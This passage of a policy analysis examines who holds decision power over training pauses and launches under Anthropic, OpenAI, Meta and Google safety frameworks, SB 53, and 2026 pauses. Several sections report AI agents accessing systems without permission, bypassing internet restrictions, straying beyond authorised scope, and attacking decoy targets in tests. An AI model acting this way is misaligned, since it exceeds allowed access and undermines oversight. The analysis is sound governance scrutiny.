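Anthropic had a similar exception in version 2.2. If another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own requirements, reasoning that it would add little to the risk. It promised that it would then acknowledge the overall danger from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Unlike OpenAI, it didn't promise to stay safer than the rival. Version 3.0 replaced this exception with the commitments to delay described earlier, which depend on what competitors do.

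Google has no separate procedure comparable to OpenAI's three conditions. Instead, the governance function that approves launches can treat rivals' models as one factor in deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Meta's position is more mixed. When deciding which catastrophic outcomes to include, Meta asks whether people could already cause them "without access to general-purpose AI", so a rival's release shouldn't remove an outcome from the list. Several of Meta's cyber scenarios similarly compare the cost and time of an attack with what would be feasible without frontier AI.

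Under Meta's framework, one route to a Critical rating requires that deploying the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario. If a rival already offered an equally capable model, the Chief AI Officer could argue that Meta's wasn't essential. The model might still be rated High, which requires only a substantial contribution. But the limit on development applies at Critical, so whether training continued could depend on that argument.

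### Who decides what an unclear rule means?

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, if the text was "unintentionally ambiguous", the company would follow the judgement of the RSO "or" the chief executive and try to clarify the wording in the next update. Anthropic didn't explain what would happen if the two disagreed about a clause's meaning. Version 3.4 gives judgement calls about the policy's meaning to the RSO.

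OpenAI's framework only partly specifies who interprets it. The SAG makes "the final determination" when it is unclear whether a model falls under the framework, yet Leadership makes "all final decisions". The more specific rule would normally win, so the SAG probably decides whether the framework covers a model. The framework names no interpreter for other ambiguities, and the chief executive would presumably settle them.

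Some of these ambiguities matter a great deal. In its cybersecurity table, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before it uses a High model on a large scale inside the company. In the neighbouring column, OpenAI explains that a model able to get around the company's technical controls could undermine its handling of every other risk, but ties this danger to models that also have "long-range autonomy", meaning the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

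The requirement may cover every model rated High for cybersecurity, since it states no other condition, or only those that are also capable of long-range autonomy, since that is the danger it is meant to address. A second table supports the broader reading, because in it OpenAI proposes to require a safeguards report on misalignment for any model rated High or Critical in any category. But OpenAI lists this under "potential response", which is weaker than a rule.

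On the narrower reading, OpenAI could give thousands of staff a model that was very good at hacking, without misalignment safeguards, as long as somebody judged that it lacked long-range autonomy. That would be hard to judge. OpenAI classes long-range autonomy as a research category, a label for abilities it often can't yet measure rigorously. I think the broader reading fits the text better, but the framework doesn't give a safety researcher who shares that view the right to insist on it.

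The governance section of Meta's framework has no general rule on interpretation. The Chief AI Officer oversees the design and operation of the whole process, so he would probably decide what the framework's conflicting passages on launch approval mean, including whether the director can approve a launch without him.

### When a company breaks its own rules

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed four lapses during the first year of its policy. It finished one round of testing three days late. It replaced some of the specified autonomy tests without amending the policy, although an ambiguous passage might have required an amendment. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and the tests in one area weren't designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for.

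Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, and the descriptions make that believable. It deserves credit for publishing them. But it responded to several of them by changing the rules. The new version extended the testing interval from three months to six, resolved the ambiguity and replaced the fixed safety margin with a more general requirement. One of the two lessons the company drew was that it "needed to incorporate more flexibility". This may have been right, since rushed tests are often bad. But the same people found the breach, judged how serious it was and proposed the amendment that kept it from recurring.

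Companies find small lapses like these when they review themselves. If an executive knowingly launched a model without a required assessment, somebody would probably have to report it for it to come to light, and the companies differ on who would receive the report.

Anthropic has changed its rules for reporting breaches the most. Under version 2.2, staff could report a possible breach anonymously, but the report went to the RSO, who also approved training and launch decisions. Complaints about the RSO's own conduct could go to the board separately. The board heard about other breaches through the RSO, who had to notify it promptly of any that posed a material risk. A revised policy on noncompliance and retaliation, which Anthropic gave to staff in February 2026 and published on 24 March, added more reporting channels and the informal route for questions mentioned earlier. Staff must now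 also be able to report to someone who doesn't report to the RSO.

Meta is still developing a procedure that will let employees report confidentially, and anonymously if they choose. It plans to update them on what it does about a report. But all reports will ultimately reach the two officers who decide on launches, as well as the internal governance team. Anonymity may not help much if only a few people saw the test results described in the report. Including the governance team offers some protection because it didn't take part in the decision.

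OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets any employee raise concerns about possible violations through a separate Raising Concerns Policy. OpenAI promises to investigate and take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if it substantiates a report. The framework doesn't identify who receives reports or who would investigate the chief executive, and it doesn't guarantee that the board will hear about reports. Google's three-sentence governance section refers to escalation procedures but includes no channel for reporting a breach.

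An outside review could catch breaches that staff don't report. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic planned to have a third party review about once a year whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. The review was to cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could have found that a required report was missing, but not that a report's conclusions were wrong.

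### What California's law requires

Until 2026, a company that broke its framework mostly risked embarrassment. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and attached penalties to some of the frameworks' promises. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the companies' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for this law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

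The law requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic summarised the other main duties when it endorsed the bill. Before deploying a powerful new model, developers must publish a report on their risk assessments and the steps they took to follow their framework. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and confidentially share summaries of their risk assessments for models used internally. They must also be "publicly accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks or face monetary penalties".

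That last duty makes a framework's wording matter much more. If a company had written that it would not launch a model until a named committee approved, launching without that approval could now cost it money. A promise to act when "appropriate" would be much harder to enforce. The law may therefore encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks, at least where breaking a commitment would be expensive.

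SB 53 also protects whistleblowers who report violations of the law or specific and substantial dangers to public safety posed by catastrophic risk. This could help the tester in the Friday case, who could report the danger even if the company broke no rule by letting the training run continue. But Anthropic's summary doesn't mention protection for anyone who stops a run without permission.

The summary also doesn't include a duty to keep a promise forever. When Anthropic described its plans for complying, it wrote that the law ensures that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable". That wording doesn't rule out abandoning them openly. Two months later, Anthropic publicly announced that it was dropping its general promise to pause training, and explained why at length.

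### Do the compliance documents name a decider?

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, 13 days before California's AI safety law took effect. The company was the first major AI developer to set out its plans in detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). When Anthropic introduced the framework, it listed the risks covered, the capability tiers, the protections for model weights and the response to safety incidents, but didn't mention who decides whether a model may be trained or launched.

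The Responsible Scaling Policy remains a separate, voluntary document. In version 3.1, Anthropic said the policy "may serve some regulatory requirements" but that the company would address duties such as those under SB 53 in other documents. A regulator trying to penalise Anthropic for ignoring the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) would first have to show that the framework required by law, and not just the voluntary policy, gives the RSO a role in the decision.

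OpenAI makes the separation even clearer by using two documents. It designates its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under the California law, and says it will use the Preparedness Framework to define its own approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. The rule that OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model is in the Preparedness Framework, and the Frontier Governance Framework has no equivalent.

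If OpenAI's chief executive ignored the halt rule, then, he might not have broken the framework that the law enforces. A lawyer for the state could point out that OpenAI describes the two documents as together setting out its practices, and that the legally enforced one refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for details of deployment governance. That argument would be stronger for the rules on who decides than for the halt rule, which is outside Appendix B.

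The legal document is broader in that it covers risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which is far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm.

The section on responsibility in OpenAI's document names two companies that regulators could fine, but no individual officer whom an engineer could call. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the California law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU's code of practice. OpenAI's incident response teams can "take action to mitigate and contain incidents", which might include stopping a training run, but the document doesn't specify who can order them to act.

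The procedure for amending the legal document is more detailed than the one for the Preparedness Framework. The SAG, executive leadership and several named officers, including the Head of Preparedness and the General Counsel, can propose updates, and the legal department runs the process. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish subsidiary's board "for oversight". The title of the section describing this procedure refers to approval, but the text doesn't name anyone who gives it. OpenAI publishes material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days of making them, so it could in principle relax a rule, launch a model under the new wording and tell the public afterwards.

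### The White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026 deals with outside auditors and board committees, both of which could make breaches easier to find. An auditor could look for a missing assessment without depending on an employee to report it, and a committee could make sure directors hear about a disputed launch. But the accord is voluntary, so any power an auditor or committee gained to block a launch or stop a training run would come from the company, which could presumably withdraw it.

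## What do the pauses and withheld releases of 2026 show about who decided?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused training and held back models, and Meta delayed a launch. These decisions show that a company can stop a valuable training run or postpone a product when it wants to. It is much less clear who had the power to make them, because the companies mostly attributed them to "we" or announced them through their chief executives. No public account seems to describe a safety official or committee stopping something that a chief executive wanted to continue.

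Several of the training pauses came after the companies' AI agents accessed, or tried to access, computer systems without permission.

| Company | What stopped | How long | Who announced or described it | Framework rule cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of Mythos | February to June | Dario Amodei, in October | None known |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | OpenAI, on 18 August | Critical threshold, but not the halt rule |
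| OpenAI | Astra work that didn't meet new security requirements | From 7 August, with different end dates | OpenAI | Critical threshold, but not the halt rule |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | OpenAI | Critical threshold, but not the halt rule |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks in summer | Anthropic, on 31 August | None known |
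| Meta | Launch of a Muse model | Not known | Mark Zuckerberg, in September | None known |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Late September to 1 October, reportedly | OpenAI | None known |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No known end date | Press reports | None known |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Amodei, on 30 November | None known |
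| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it gets better at flagging misuse | Amodei, on 30 November | None known |

### OpenAI's August pauses

The invented Friday case came close to happening at OpenAI. On the night of Thursday 6 August, the company concluded it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, announced a pause in "internal activities involving Astra that do not yet meet" stricter security requirements. Work that already met them could continue.

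On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Before that, it had stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while smaller runs produced evidence about how the models behaved. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

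OpenAI doesn't say in any of the three posts who ordered these pauses or who allowed work to resume, and it doesn't mention the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the board or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Sam Altman, the chief executive, publicly defended the August pause. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, he said it was in line with the company's commitment to intervene when its models' capabilities outpaced its ability to keep them safe. His defence doesn't show that he made the decision, because a chief executive would normally explain such a decision whoever had made it.

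Altman or someone he designated still most likely decided on the pause, because the Preparedness Framework gives them all final decisions. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) may have recommended it, or research managers may have stopped the work themselves and told him afterwards. The restart on 28 August is even harder to interpret, because OpenAI could have published the same sentence about its new requirements whether the SAG endorsed the restart or wanted to wait and was overruled.

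### Did OpenAI follow its rule on Critical models?

OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September and began rolling it out as GPT-6 Astra two days later. That seems hard to reconcile with its framework's instruction to "halt further development" of a Critical model.

A Critical rating triggers a halt that lasts only until OpenAI has specified protections that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI worked on those protections throughout August, before it formally gave Astra the rating. If they were complete by 1 September, OpenAI had met the condition for ending a halt before the rating could trigger one.

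OpenAI doesn't make this argument, and none of its three posts mentions the halt instruction. On 1 September, it wrote that a Critical model "requires stronger safeguards during development and before release", which restates the framework's more general rule. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) went further, reporting that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, "as required by the company's preparedness framework".

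Between 7 August and 1 September, OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical but continued some of the model's training. Whether it should have stopped all work on Astra is a harder question. OpenAI could argue that the halt rule didn't apply until it had confirmed the rating, but Astra may have been just as dangerous on 7 August, when OpenAI had less evidence. OpenAI deserves some credit for tightening security before the rating was final.

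OpenAI's standard seems to have been unfinished on 7 August, at least for its larger runs. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements over several weeks. It also held back the larger runs while it established "higher bars" for the environments in which they would take place. OpenAI could also argue that it had already specified the necessary protections in its 7 August post, which listed isolated testing environments, restricted network access, stronger protection for the model's weights and extra monitoring. If that list was enough, a halt could have ended on the day it began.

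I think OpenAI followed the purpose of the rule better than its wording. It stopped only the work for which the available protections were inadequate. The framework calls for a halt to further development, with no exception for smaller or better-protected runs.

OpenAI also acted as though the danger extended to Astra's successors, holding back runs for "future versions of Astra" the longest. The halt rule may not cover successors, and OpenAI didn't say that the framework required the delay, so it could treat the next successor differently.

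### How OpenAI justified releasing Astra

OpenAI tied Astra's release to its framework more closely than it did any of the pauses. On 1 September, it wrote that it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release under our Preparedness Framework", which is the framework's test for deployment.

OpenAI had apparently decided to release Astra well before then. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on 10 August that the company was pausing parts of its work on the model but would eventually release it. The assessment could still affect the release date and the safeguards, but an advisory group that opposed any release would have had to argue against a plan the company had already announced.

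The test results left plenty of room for judgement. In tests designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, but it still failed to refuse about one request in twelve. OpenAI added filters, monitoring and restrictions on suspicious accounts, and initially gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

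OpenAI also tested whether its models would attack nearby systems when they couldn't easily complete a task. With its production safeguards off, Sol tried to reach decoy targets in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but test results can't determine how much remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI published its conclusion that the safeguards were sufficient but didn't disclose what the SAG had recommended.

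OpenAI has since launched GPT-6 Cyber, which has the same rating. In practice, a Critical rating requires OpenAI to have stronger protections but hasn't kept either model off the market.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped much more work in late September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company's plan to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The pause therefore covered some internal use of finished models as well as training. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. The pause reportedly ended on 1 October.

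Restarting required somebody to be confident, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have said who. The teams that respond to OpenAI's monitoring alarms might have stopped the run that caused concern. Pausing all the most capable models is a much broader step, so it probably needed approval from senior management.

The Critical-level rule doesn't fully explain this pause either, because OpenAI was responding to an agent's actions and the rule is triggered by a model's capabilities. The framework's general requirement for adequate safeguards while developing a Critical model may still have applied.

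Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, discussed the pause in a post on 30 November. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company said it had paused at a "real competitive cost" and was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. This suggests that its leaders considered competition and paused anyway, but it doesn't establish whether any of them had first opposed the pause.

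Soon after the September pause began, the press reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal safety tests. The newsletter Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns raised by internal researchers, but identifies the decision-maker only as "the company", which "chose not to proceed, at least for now".

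This is the nearest public example of safety concerns stopping a finished product at OpenAI, but it lacks the main feature of the Tuesday case, an executive who wants to launch anyway. The researchers were probably arguing with leaders who were willing to listen, and Altman may have agreed as soon as he saw the results. He had already told staff that OpenAI could slow its development, according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, the company's top scientist, had written that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

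The framework may have supported the researchers too. When OpenAI released the first Astra, it said that safeguards for a model with such hacking abilities had to detect and contain unauthorised actions quickly. A successor that didn't stay within its scope could have failed that requirement. But no public statement seems to say that OpenAI shelved the successor for breaking a particular rule.

### Did Anthropic's policy require its pauses?

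Anthropic's 2026 pauses appear to have been voluntary. Version 3 of its policy requires a delay only under certain conditions, and the company doesn't appear to have said that any of the pauses met them.

The longest delay was to the release of Mythos. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held it back from February to June, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter post by Tech Trenches. He said Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. That is a substantial sacrifice if he is right about the lead, but he made the claim several months later while defending the company's record.

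Anthropic also paused some training in the summer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic's own post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, described a narrower pause, covering higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Other training could continue while Anthropic stopped using those environments.

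The policy doesn't require Anthropic to pause training after an incident. Either the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) or the chief executive could have acted, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have disclosed which did.

### The delay from November to January

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). He added that no incident had caused it and that Anthropic "undertook it proactively" (quoted in Global News, *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says*). He didn't present the delay as a duty under the policy, and Anthropic will extend it if not satisfied with its progress by January.

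Anthropic had made the decision at least five weeks before he announced it. Tech Trenches points out that the company's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, disclosed a delay of "more than a month". US law requires most of a company's directors to sign such a filing, so the board presumably knew about the delay by then. It may have approved the decision or only read about it in a draft.

The transfer of staff is a better clue to who decided. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from teams that build and run its models, to safety and security work. It was also moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. The RSO might have blocked the training run by withholding approval, but the policy doesn't give the RSO authority to reassign so many people. The chief executive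 must at least have supported the effort, even if the RSO first insisted on the delay.

Outsiders can't easily check how much the delay changed. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are ready. The author still believes some delay took place, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller-scale research has continued, and Amodei acknowledges that it will recover some of the lost time.

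WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day. The rise therefore doesn't prove that investors welcomed the delay, but it does suggest that the announcement put little immediate pressure on Amodei to reverse course, so the delay wasn't a severe test of whether the RSO could delay a training run against his wishes.

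In the same period, Anthropic postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. These decisions were separate from the delay in pre-training, and different people could have made them. Before these decisions, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and updated versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches.

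### The 14-day wait before a model helps build its successor

Amodei also announced a rule that applies without anyone ordering a halt. For 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, its staff may use that model for alignment, security and other safety work, but not for research to make future models more capable.

The two-week wait is meant to slow a cycle in which each model quickly helps to build a better one. It gives staff time to study the new model before it influences the next. By default, the new model cannot be used for capabilities research during the wait, but it can be used afterward. Nobody has to certify that the model is safe before that research begins, so safety staff have time to object but cannot veto its use.

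Version 3.4 of the policy has no such rule. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and writes that Anthropic hopes to formalise its new steps over time. Until it does, the company can presumably shorten or waive the wait without the board approval required to amend the policy.

Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work. If an engineer used a new model to design training exercises that made its successor more honest and better at long tasks, the engineer could call the project either alignment or capabilities research. Anthropic doesn't appear to have said who would decide between the two, though the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) would be a natural choice.

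Fourteen days is also shorter than the 30 days the policy allows for publishing an analysis of a risky internal model, so staff could start using the model to improve its successor before outsiders saw the analysis.

Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on the whole industry. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a qualified agency could extend the wait. That power would be a much stronger check than Anthropic's own rule, because someone outside the company could decide that a model wasn't ready.

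### Meta's delay and Google's silence

In September, Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, while implying that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. His statement, reported in ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), doesn't show whether he or Alexandr Wang, the Chief AI Officer, decided to delay the model.

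Google doesn't appear to have announced a comparable safety pause in 2026. Freedom Bunker reports that it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", the process that Anthropic's 14-day wait is meant to slow. Google may have held models back privately, since its framework doesn't require it to announce a refusal.

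### Why public pauses are weak evidence of who has power

The announcements described here don't show that a safety body had real power over a chief executive. Evidence of that would be a case in which the two disagreed and the safety body won. For example, a chief executive could say that they wanted to release a model but the RSO refused, or a company could publish an advisory group's recommendation alongside the executive's first decision.

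Safety staff may still influence these decisions even if they seldom use their formal powers. Executives may drop a plan because they expect the RSO or the SAG to oppose it, and then there would be no dispute to report.

But the public record probably also makes the companies look more cautious than they are. A pause attracts attention and can improve a company's reputation. If an executive overruled the safety staff and nothing went wrong, outsiders would see only an ordinary launch.

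The pauses are also weak evidence that Anthropic would keep Amodei's promise to stop if it couldn't build AI safely, which Mowshowitz questions in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic postponed work it intended to resume, which is much easier than giving it up.

### Can the embedded evaluators block anything?

Outside evaluators could help complete the record of who decided. In September, Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with "employee-like access", and OpenAI made a similar commitment. In October, Anthropic agreed to let one such evaluator, METR, assess its models and safety practices. METR's researchers reviewed internal data and interviewed staff before publishing their estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving.

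The evaluators can probably report what they find but not block a launch or a training run. Employee-like access would let them see more, but most employees can't block either one. Under Amodei's proposals for legislation, as UA.News summarises them, embedded evaluators would check how well a company followed its safety rules, while a regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. Neither company appears to have announced that it has voluntarily given evaluators a veto.

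Even the evaluators' access may be narrower than the companies promised. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but says the companies aren't providing full employee-like access, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator who can read test results but not the messages between safety staff and executives might learn that a model was dangerous without learning who had wanted to release it.

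An evaluator with access to those messages and permission to publish could reveal that the SAG had advised against a launch or that the RSO had refused to approve a run. The company could still go ahead, but it would be harder for a chief executive to overrule the safety staff in private.
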